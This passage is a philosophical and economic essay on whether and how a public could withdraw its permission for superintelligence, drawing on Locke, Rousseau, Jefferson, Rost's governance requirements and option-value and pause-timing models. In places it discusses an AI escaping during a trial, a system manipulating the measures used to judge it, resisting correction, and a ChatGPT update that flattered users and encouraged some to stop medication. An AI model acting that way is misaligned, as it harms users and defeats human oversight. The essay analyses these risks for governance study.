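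In his *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke treats political power as a trust. Lawmakers hold it for a purpose, and if they plainly neglect that purpose, he argues, it returns to the people. The people also judge whether this has happened, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may decide whether the deputy is doing the job. An individual who has expressly consented to join a society, however, remains a subject for life unless the government is dissolved or releases him (section 121).

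In section 243 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that a people who set up a legislature with no end date cannot take back its power while that government lasts. They recover it only if the rulers forfeit it by misconduct, or if the people set a time limit at the start. If authorizing superintelligence worked the same way, voters who had granted open-ended permission would have to show that the operators had betrayed them. Having learned more, or having come to want a different kind of life, would not be enough. If they had instead granted permission for ten years, they could let it lapse.

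Locke also limits what a people can grant. He argues that nobody may hand over their own preservation to someone else's absolute and arbitrary will, because nobody has that much power over their own life, so a society can't do it either. God and nature, he says, forbid people to abandon their own preservation. On this view, an authorization that gave control over everyone's survival to a system they could not stop would be void from the start. Readers who reject Locke's appeal to God and nature could reach a similar conclusion from Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery.

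Locke argued that people must have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, because telling them to look after their liberty once they are in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief". To critics who feared constant rebellion, he replied that people put up with a great deal and act only when a long series of abuses makes their rulers' intentions plain. He compared them to passengers whose captain keeps returning to a course for Algiers, where pirates sold captives as slaves. People might not get such a warning from a superintelligence, because a system that planned far better than they did could pursue an aim that nobody recognized until it had been achieved. They might also be unable to use force, Locke's last resort, if they relied on the system for food and defense.

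Rousseau gives the people the widest power to change its mind. He argues that a sovereign people may want what a ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow, because "it is absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". A people that simply promised to obey would stop being a people. Rulers are therefore only officers, whom the people can appoint and dismiss as it likes. In a later chapter, *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, he concludes that citizens can revoke any law, even the agreement that founded the state.

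Rousseau thought that changing an established government was always dangerous, and he advised people to leave it alone unless it had become incompatible with the public good. But this was advice about policy, and the people had a right to ignore it. He also distrusted rulers who treat silence as agreement. Silence counts only if people are free to object, and rulers can produce it by banning meetings in the name of keeping the peace. The decemvirs, ten officials who governed early Rome, tried to stay in power by forbidding the popular assembly to meet. Rousseau therefore wanted regular assemblies that needed no summons. Each would open with two separate votes that nobody could remove from the agenda: whether to keep the present form of government, and whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it.

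Both votes would be useful for superintelligence, because a public might want to keep the technology but remove the company in charge, or trust the company but no longer want the technology. A single vote on renewal would not distinguish between these views.

Rousseau's argument has weak points, though. People bind themselves for the future whenever they make a promise, and there is nothing absurd about that. He himself accepts that a state can make binding agreements with outsiders, so long as it doesn't give away part of itself or submit to another sovereign. This would allow a promise to compensate developers. His theory also protects the people as a body much better than it protects any one citizen. Members give up all their rights to the community, which may compel anyone who resists the general will. Rousseau notoriously calls this forcing them "to be free". His theory therefore wouldn't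 protect a citizen who refused superintelligence while the majority still wanted it.

### Permissions that expire

Under Rousseau's scheme, the assembly would have to vote to end a government, whereas Thomas Jefferson proposed that laws should expire automatically. In a letter to James Madison of September 6, 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. In the extracts in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson*, he compares generations to independent nations, with only the law of nature governing relations between them. Because "the earth belongs always to the living generation", he concluded, every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and enforcing it for longer is "an act of force". Jefferson and Madison both took 19 years as the span of a generation, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025).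 Jefferson had calculated this from mortality tables, which suggested that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years.

Jefferson argued in the same letter that laws should expire even though later generations can repeal the ones they dislike. Repeal would be as good as expiry only if the majority could always get its way, and it can't, because representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures and private interests lead representatives astray. This is probably his most useful point for superintelligence. If a permission lasts until lawmakers repeal it, the system keeps running when the legislature is deadlocked or the developers have lobbied it successfully. A fixed expiry date would end the permission despite a deadlock, and the developers would have to persuade the public again.

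Madison replied in February 1790 with several objections. The best known, as the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarizes it, is that the living owe a debt for the improvements they inherit from the dead, including the Constitution. He also worried that a government that lapsed at fixed intervals would lose the respect that comes with age, that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end, and that a gap between governments would be dangerous. Finally, he thought that if only people's own agreement could bind them, as Jefferson's principle implied, every law would need fresh and unanimous consent each time a child came of age. In his view, society could work only if people who didn't object counted as having agreed.

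Hospitals that relied on superintelligence would face the kind of uncertainty that Madison expected for property, though lawmakers could reduce it by voting a year or two before the expiry date. Madison's point about debt is weaker here, because gratitude for a cure may be a reason to pay its inventors, but people don't usually owe their benefactors permanent authority over their lives. Tacit agreement means something only where people could have objected, as Rousseau saw. Nineteen years also looks too long. Jefferson chose it to match the rate at which voters die, but a permission for superintelligence could go out of date much sooner because the systems had changed.

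### Binding the future to protect it

Constitutions are evidence that a people can benefit from binding itself. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster explored the idea that a nation, like Odysseus at the mast, may restrain itself in advance because it expects to be tempted. The political theorist Stephen Holmes later argued that constitutional rules also give people powers they would otherwise lack, much as grammar makes it possible to say things. Voters can't choose a government unless a rule already sets who may vote and when, and they can't choose well if the winners may silence their critics. A rule against abolishing elections preserves many choices for later majorities by denying today's majority one option.

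Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the comparison with Odysseus flatters constitution-makers too much. Odysseus knows that the song will derange him. Citizens who later want to change a constitutional right are usually sane, and they disagree with the people who wrote it for reasons that some people already held when it was adopted. Waldron imagines Bridget, who is torn between different views of religion. She settles on a strict one and gives a friend the keys to her theological library, with instructions never to return them. Some weeks later she has doubts and asks for the keys. It is far from clear that refusing would respect her autonomy, because it would enforce one side of a question on which she is honestly divided. Elster himself later accepted that constitution-makers often aim to bind other people rather than themselves.

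Holmes's defense suggests asking whether an entrenched rule leaves later voters with more decisions to make or fewer. Germany's constitution does well by that standard. It forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, which takes away very little that later voters need to govern themselves. Its final article also allows for a new constitution if the German people freely adopt one. An irrevocable authorization of superintelligence does badly because it would entrench a power over people, while the German clauses entrench limits on power. Constitutions also depend on judges and officials who can stop enforcing them, whereas a superintelligence might be able to enforce its own position.

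Supporters could answer that superintelligence would protect later choice by preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war that left nobody to choose. If that were true, it would be a serious reason to build it, but it would justify making the permission permanent only if the system could not protect people otherwise, perhaps because an enemy could use any off switch to disable their defenses. Waldron's objection would still apply, because voters would disagree about whether the danger justified giving up the switch, and a permanent permission would settle the argument in favor of whoever was ahead on the day of the vote. A permanent ban would have the same fault, since opponents of superintelligence in 2026 have no better claim than its supporters to decide for the people of 2060. A later legislature could, however, repeal an ordinary ban by passing another law.

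### Finding out whether the permission still stands

A public that keeps the right to withdraw its permission still has to know what it has permitted. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that authority itself depends on this knowledge. He observes that computer systems increasingly govern people, for example by deciding who gets welfare or which posts a platform removes. He argues that using such power well is not enough to give anyone a right to it. Those who hold it also need democratic authorization, and reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether they have it.

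In one of Lazar's examples, a town picks 100 residents at random to serve as litter constables. A computer selects them in secret and keeps no record. One of them orders a passerby to pick up some litter but can't prove that he has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. The same reasoning applies to withdrawal. Withdrawing consent makes an act impermissible again, so people need to be able to tell whether the consent is current. A superintelligence would therefore need something like a public license, with a stated scope and an end date. If its operators had upgraded it so often that nobody could tell whether the running system was the one voters had approved, the permission would be in doubt even though nobody had withdrawn it.

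According to Lazar, citizens need to understand enough about the system as a whole to tell whether its operators are using their power properly, but they don't need to understand every detail or decision. That is a reasonable standard for a welfare algorithm, but a superintelligence might be too complicated to meet it.

There may also be no single permission to withdraw. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They want a "democratic greenlight" before companies pursue it, in addition to safety rules. But they expect people to hand over one governing task after another to a system that does each better, until people have given it blanket authority without ever deciding to. They doubt that human supervisors would prevent this, since decades of research on automation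 suggest that people left to oversee a machine often fail to use its controls.

It may be just as hard to establish what the public now wants. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a people has no will apart from the procedures used to find it. They illustrate this with seven voters and three candidates, but the options could equally be to keep a superintelligence running, restrict it or shut it down.

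- Four voters prefer keeping it to restricting it, and restricting it to shutting it down.
- Two voters prefer restricting it to shutting it down, and shutting it down to keeping it.
- One voter prefers shutting it down to restricting it, and restricting it to keeping it.

If officials count only first choices, the option to keep it wins with four votes out of seven. If they use the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the option to restrict it wins by nine points to eight.

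Sometimes no option beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose a third of voters rank the policies keep, restrict, shut down; another third rank them restrict, shut down, keep; and the rest rank them shut down, keep, restrict. Two thirds then prefer keeping the system to restricting it, two thirds prefer restricting it to shutting it down, and two thirds prefer shutting it down to keeping it. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the result. Lawmakers should therefore fix the procedure for withdrawal before anyone knows whom it will favor. But the public's wishes are sometimes clearer. If 80% of voters ranked shutting the system down first, both of the counting rules above would give the same answer.

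Between votes, people would need a way to report what the system was doing to them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting anyone affected by an AI system file a report. An administrator would look for patterns across the reports, and some patterns would trigger action. Their main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues regard democratic consent as continuing for as long as a government is in power, and they count citizens' ability "to revoke consent" as part of the government's legitimacy. They think the public needs a comparable role once an AI system is in use.

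Reporting is much weaker than revocation, however. In April 2025 the users complained, but the company decided what to do. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a company running its own reporting scheme may ignore the results, and that an outside administrator can't change the system. When Mozilla used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube was recommending videos people regretted watching, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. People can also only report harms they notice, and they would probably notice a drug's side effects sooner than a gradual loss of control over public decisions. Lawmakers could make reporting stronger by requiring a vote on the permission whenever reports fit certain patterns.

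### Renewing what nobody can judge

Voters can judge a human government because they can follow its reasons and recognize many of its mistakes. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume the rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds. To see what happens without that similarity, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution confines it to that role, and it needs regular reauthorization. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and they keep authority over everything else. Rost assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

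The framework sets six requirements, which Rost first tries out on existing institutions and then applies to this imaginary one.

| Requirement | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the case for its power? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalize it? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
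| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
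| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would appear however engineers built the system. The argument for the legitimacy failure depends on distinguishing reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people cannot understand. The Wisconsin algorithm was hidden because its developer claimed trade secrecy, and the state's supreme court let judges use it only with warnings about its limits. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but a superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with complete access. Rost accepts that this failure would become an engineering problem if better tools could make the system's reasoning clear.

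Subsidiarity fails because the system's role would keep growing, even though each extension could be democratic. Legislatures would see it doing well and give it more to do, it would exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards, and the limits of its role would be vague from the start. Resilience fails because everything would depend on one system. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the system's role, and that several systems could check one another.

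The remaining structural failure, non-domination, bears most directly on revocation. Rost takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that citizens can live freely under a government only if they can contest its decisions and share control over it. When an existing institution dominates people, they can replace its officials or narrow its mandate. A superintelligence would dominate people because it was far more capable than they were, and changing its mandate would not alter that. A vote beforehand would not help either, because even voters who freely chose to live under such a system would then be subject to a power they could not check.

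Lazar rejects non-domination as an ideal because he thinks it is impossible to eliminate every possibility of interference, and undesirable to try. He aims instead to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. This objection is fair against the strictest form of the ideal, since any army could stage a coup, and that alone does not make citizens slaves. But Lazar also thinks that one-way power is in tension with equality and collective self-determination, even when the people who hold it use it well. So both he and Pettit have reason to want effective revocation, because people who can stop a system have some power over it in return.

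The failures matter more in combination. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, judge whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else, so one weak check leaves the others working. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on people's ability to evaluate what it was doing, so they would fail together. Corrigibility is a further difficulty, because the system would have to accept limits it could overcome. Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, but a Roman dictator had only a limited advantage over his fellow citizens and had to go on living among them.

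Rost's framework may assume its conclusion. Its requirements come from democratic theory, which already expects citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do, so a ruler beyond human understanding was likely to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which a rigged test would not produce. Those results show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that legitimate authority requires understanding. Someone who judges governments only by their outcomes would still reject the test.

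In Rost's account, regular reauthorization is supposed to keep the public in charge, but Rost also concludes that formal authorization "becomes nominal" when people can't meaningfully contest how they are governed. This could happen at a renewal vote. Voters would want to know whether the last ten years had gone better than they would have without the system. Nobody could observe the alternative, so they would need a model of it, and the best model might be the system's own. They would also want to know whether the system had kept to its role, but only someone who could follow its reasoning could tell them. A 70% vote to renew might show little more than that people were content with what they could see.

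The vote would still have some value, because people can refuse a power without understanding it, even though they would need to understand it to judge whether it is justified. A patient may turn down an operation when she can't follow the reasons for it, and a public could decline to renew a system precisely because nobody understood it. This is another reason to let the permission lapse unless a clear majority renews it.

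### The case from results

Some philosophers would say this asks too much of voters. If institutions are legitimate because they produce just outcomes, then a system that reliably produced better ones would have a good claim to govern, whether or not anyone understood it. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI governance. It has moral weight, because if elected governments let children die of diseases that a superintelligence would have prevented, the parents might not accept democratic procedure as a justification.

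The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more careful version in his "service conception" of authority. As Rost explains, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Someone who wants to avoid poisoning her family will probably do better by following a food-safety agency's rules than by trusting her own judgment. She doesn't need to understand the chemistry, as long as she can see that people who follow the rules seldom fall ill.

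Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority but doubts that it would work if the system were far more capable than people. The system might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it. To check whether those measures were any good, people would need the same abilities they had turned to the system for.

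This reply seems too strong for some jobs. People don't need superhuman ability to count deaths from malaria, and they could compare regions that used the system with regions that didn't. Rost allows for this by suggesting that such a system work only where people can judge the outcomes. The reply is much more convincing when the job is setting a society's priorities, because people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Knowing best is also different from having a right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat without having the authority to make her eat it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

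Neither argument from results supports giving authority away for good. If good results justify the system's power, the justification lasts only as long as the results do, and people need a way to stop the system if it gets worse. Someone who cared only about results could still favor a permanent grant if she were sure that the public would withdraw consent by mistake more often than the system would go wrong. But she would have to predict how the system would behave long after the public had lost the power to respond.

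## What formal models say about waiting, refusing and approving

The case for asking the public before anyone builds superintelligence depends largely on approval being harder to reverse than refusal. A country that refuses this year can reconsider next year, but one that approves may never get another chance to refuse. If so, an unsure public should wait, even when approval looks slightly better on current evidence. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when they wanted to know how much wild land a government should develop.

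### The value of keeping a choice open

A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still develop it next year, but if it develops the valley now, it cannot bring back a rare plant that the construction wipes out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzed what this difference is worth, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Economists now use the term quasi-option value for the extra worth of keeping a choice open when the chooser will learn more before having to make it. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible option and an opportunity to learn.

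Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model in two periods. Applied to superintelligence instead of land, and with simpler symbols, it has these parts:

- θ (theta) is the unknown truth about superintelligence, such as whether people will be able to control it.
- B₁(0) is the public's benefit in the first period if it refuses for now, and B₁(1) is its benefit if it approves.
- B₂(0, θ) is the benefit in the second period if the public still has not approved, and B₂(1, θ) is the benefit if it has.
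- E means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

Approval in the first period also settles the second, so learning θ later makes no difference to its value:

A = B₁(1) + E(B₂(1, θ))

If the public refuses for now and learns nothing, it has to make its second choice on the same averages as before. Waiting is then worth

N = B₁(0) + the larger of E(B₂(0, θ)) and E(B₂(1, θ))

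If the public does learn θ in time, it can choose whichever option is better in the actual case. Waiting is then worth

L = B₁(0) + E(the larger of B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ))

Quasi-option value is L − N. It is never negative, because someone who can pick the better option in each case does at least as well on average as someone who must pick one option for all cases. A public that expects to learn θ should wait if L is greater than A.

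Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild, perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it, yet preservation still had an option value of $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop the land at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. Quasi-option value makes an irreversible choice harder to justify but does not rule it out.

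### An illustrative vote

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 0.7 probability of turning out well, which would be worth +100 to the public, and a 0.3 probability of turning out badly, which would be worth −200. Refusing it is worth 0. Approving now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, so a public that had to make a final decision today should approve.

Now suppose the public can wait a year, which lowers its payoff by 5, and will then know the truth. It will approve only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65. If the public learns nothing in that year, it will face the same gamble at the end of it, and waiting is worth only 10 − 5 = 5. The quasi-option value is the difference, 60. If the year has only a probability k of revealing the truth, waiting is worth 5 + 60k, which is more than the 10 from approving now as long as k is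 more than one in twelve.

This result assumes that nobody can withdraw a bad approval. If the public could withdraw it, and had lost a total of 20 by the time the system stopped, approving now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, only 1 less than waiting. The public could then find out about superintelligence by trying it, and the asymmetry would nearly vanish.

The result also depends on the public being able to reconsider a refusal. Suppose a refusal becomes permanent with probability r, and a permanent refusal is worth 0 to the public before subtracting the 5 lost by waiting. Waiting is then worth 70(1 − r) − 5, and approving now is better once r exceeds about 0.79.

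The two assumptions can fail together. If w is the probability that the public could withdraw a bad approval in time, approving now is worth 10 + 54w and waiting is worth 65 − 70r. The table shows where the better choice changes.

| Chance that the public could withdraw a bad approval in time (w) | Approving now is better if the chance of a permanent refusal (r) exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 |
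| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Believing in the asymmetry therefore means believing that w and r are both fairly low. Developers who want approval have a reason to raise w by giving the public a working off switch. But w would probably fall the longer a system ran, especially if people lost the skills to manage without it, as some formal models predict.

### Learning by waiting and learning by building

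Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a wild plant, since botanists discover its uses by studying it, not by building on its habitat. The assumption is much less clearly reasonable for superintelligence. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a burst of progress in safety once researchers have the actual system to test. Before that, they can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. If he is right, the public may learn little of what it most needs to know during a year of refusal.

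A limited trial is one way to avoid this problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, finds that the pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. The public in the example can also do better with a trial than by waiting. If the public would learn nothing by waiting, but would learn the truth from a trial costing 15, the trial would be worth 70 − 15 = 55, far more than approving outright.

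However, Tewari's firm can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent. A dangerous superintelligence might escape during its trial, and then the public would suffer the full loss of 200. If a dangerous system escaped with probability q, the trial would be worth 55 − 60q. At q = 0.5 that is 25, which is still better than approving outright but much worse than waiting, if waiting could reveal whether the system is dangerous. Permitting a trial would also be partly irreversible, so the public would face the original choice again on a smaller scale.

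### Deaths during the delay

In the example, waiting reduced the payoff by only 5. If it reduced the payoff by more than 60, approving now would be better even though waiting would reveal the truth. Bostrom thinks people who favor a long halt underestimate this loss. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, while critics have compared it to Russian roulette.

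His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

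The 97% threshold leaves out the possibility of waiting a few years and then launching, and it depends heavily on the assumed 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to about 33%. The calculation also treats a 3% chance of living 1,400 years as slightly better than an ordinary lifespan, and few people would take that bet. Bostrom observes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and some of his later models allow for this.

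Those later models are more relevant to a public deciding whether to wait. In them, safety research gradually lowers the risk while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and often much less. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but useful. If the risk is extreme and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

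In many of the settings he tries, Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version, developers test the system repeatedly during the pause, and the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed deployment date. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision. Bostrom therefore values keeping the choice open, as supporters of a long halt do, but disagrees with them about how long that is worth doing.

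Bostrom's figures probably overstate the harm of short delays. A life expectancy of 40 years at a constant death rate means that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If a launch today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting a year would have to reduce that risk by about 2 percentage points to save lives on balance at Bostrom's death rate, but only by about 0.6 points at the actual rate.

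Bostrom's point that delay harms some people more than others is harder to answer. People who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A refusal this year is final for someone who will die before the public can reconsider it next year. The asymmetry therefore holds for the public as a continuing body but not for every member. A catastrophe after approval would still be worse in one respect, because nobody would be left to reconsider the decision.

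The models count only the interests of people who are already alive. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not endorse this moral view all things considered. Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has less time to wait than most people, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

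### Rivals, and bans that are hard to leave

A public can also lose its chance to reconsider if someone else builds superintelligence first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt.

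The force of this objection depends on what the rival would build, and it is strongest for people who fear the rival more than the technology. In the example, suppose a rival launches with probability s while the public waits. If the rival's system offers the public the same gamble as the public's own system, waiting is worth 65 − 60s, and approving now is better only if s exceeds about 0.92. If the rival would keep most of the benefits, so that a good outcome is worth only 50 to the public, waiting is worth 65 − 95s, and approving now is better once s exceeds about 0.58.

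An international ban would deal with rivals, but it might make the refusal permanent. Scher and colleagues have drafted a detailed version. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits large-scale AI training and research toward superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. Members could keep using existing AI under supervision.

Article XV of the draft, on withdrawal, sets no end date for the agreement. A country may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must help the other members ensure that it cannot build or run dangerous AI after leaving. It must either send its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment abroad, to places the coalition's council approves, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it remains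 exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include hacking to sabotage AI projects, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

Under these terms, voters who changed their minds about refusing superintelligence could take their country out of the agreement, but the country still couldn't build it. They would have revoked their refusal only in law, and critics expect the same problem with revoking approval.

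Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the exit terms are stricter than those they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice. They defend the stricter terms by arguing that a country that left and raced toward superintelligence would endanger everyone else and might prompt others to follow. They point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. This is a good reason to stop one public from taking an irreversible risk on behalf of all the others, but the terms also mean that no single country could refuse now and reconsider next year.

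The coalition as a whole could reconsider more easily. The agreement's Executive Council, which would begin with just the United States and China, could amend any part of the agreement by consensus and would hold a review conference every three years. Other members could only recommend changes. A public in Brazil or Nigeria might therefore be bound by the ban for as long as either Washington or Beijing wanted to keep it, while those two governments could agree to lift it at any time.

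The draft would make a restart easier by letting members keep making and using chips under supervision, so most of the hardware would still exist. Treaties with no end date can also end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one in 1987, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the United States left it in 2019. Governments have also reversed national bans on nuclear power, and any ban lasts only as long as officials keep enforcing it. For the world as a whole, r is therefore probably well below 0.79, though it could be higher for a small country acting alone.

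However, when a ban is lifted, the public might not face the same choice it had postponed, because development could go much faster if chips had accumulated during the ban. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns about this, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire.

### When to pause a project already under way

In the two-period model, the public makes the whole decision before development begins. But a public might approve development and later want to interrupt it, and it would then have to decide when. The economist Li Gan derives an exact condition for when to interrupt in a model of a single AI company (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries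 a 75% probability of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project.

At any moment, the monthly rate of catastrophe in the model is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating the current system, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and speed is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger. A pause reduces speed to zero and gives researchers time to add to S, but the current system keeps running, so h remains.

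Pausing early protects more of the development that follows. Pausing later may teach more, because stronger AI can make safety research more productive and lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Gan compares two pauses of the same length, followed by the same course of development. The later pause leaves less total danger if and only if its extra protection after the later date is greater than the sum of two things:

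- the protection that the earlier pause would have given between the two dates
- the extra danger of running the more advanced system during the later pause, compared with running the weaker one during the earlier pause

With the AI Futures Project's figures, it is best to start a 12-month pause at once if safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last. The pause then cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting at once is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If instead half of early knowledge is lost, the best start is month 2, but the gain over starting at once is negligible. Waiting much longer is best only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge is lost. The best start is then month 9, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

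In these cases, pausing too early is at most about 3 percentage points worse than pausing at the best time, but pausing too late can do much more harm. In a simplified version of the model, in which development resumes after the pause exactly as it would have gone, a pause that starts after about month 16 raises the total risk. By then the current system is already dangerous, and little development remains that knowledge gained during the pause could make safer. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, which is less time than most countries need to hold a referendum. A public that changed its mind that late would have to withdraw permission to operate the existing system, because stopping further development would no longer be enough.

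These results depend on the strong assumptions that the company obeys the rules, its computing power grows whatever happens, and the danger ends when the period does. The model represents rivals only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay. Gan's condition for choosing between the two pauses is exact within the model, but the months and percentages are no more reliable than the judgments they are based on.

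### Learning what one wants

All of these models assume that the public knows what it values and is unsure only about the facts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies people who are also unsure what they want, and proves that pausing to refine their values before acting has a positive expected value under certain conditions.

The proof treats a vaguely described option as a bundle of more specific ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voters value superintelligence at 10. On reflection, they distinguish a version that only does medical research, which they value at 60, from one that also governs them, which they value at −40. If they had thought the two equally likely, their original 10 was the average. Now that they can tell the two apart, they can choose the medical version and get 60. The best item in a bundle is always worth at least the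 average, and worth more if the items differ in value.

The theorem has three conditions:

- People do not expect reflection to make the original option look better or worse on average.
- They think it possible that reflection will reveal versions that differ in value.
- Reflection costs nothing.

London and Mohseni also consider a case where each round of reflection carries a fixed loss and brings a smaller gain than the last. People should then continue until the next round's loss would exceed its expected gain, and they should not start if this is already true of the first round. Bostrom could accept this and reply that the loss is high from the beginning, because 170,000 people die every day.

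This supports public deliberation before a vote, such as the citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes. But the theorem assumes that the person who reflects can choose between the versions, and the gain comes from that choice. If voters approved "superintelligence" and the developer decided what it would do, voters would understand their wishes better, but those wishes would be no more likely to be met. For voters to benefit, the permission would have to specify the version they had chosen.

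Members of the public also disagree with one another. London and Mohseni extend their results to pairs of people in conflict, such as an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Once they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, both can have what they want. Some people who want cures and some who fear losing control might find a similar bargain in a restricted medical system, though it would not satisfy anyone who objected to building superintelligence at all.

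The theorem is less helpful once a system is in use. London and Mohseni exclude experiences that transform what people want, and living with a superintelligence for ten years could be one. The first condition would also fail if people expected the system to improve their opinion of it over time, whatever its merits.

### Consent and expected value

Fisher and Hanemann calculate option value from a planner's point of view. When they consider measuring it with a survey, they propose questioning "a sophisticated decision maker, not a member of the general public." In the worked example, waiting is worth 65 whether voters choose it or a company chooses it without asking them. Expected value calculations rank the options but don't determine who has the right to choose.

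The models also average benefits and harms across people. An approval worth 10 to the public as a whole might save many elderly patients while exposing young people, who had time to wait, to a risk they had voted against. The total would still be 10 if everyone had agreed to the risk.

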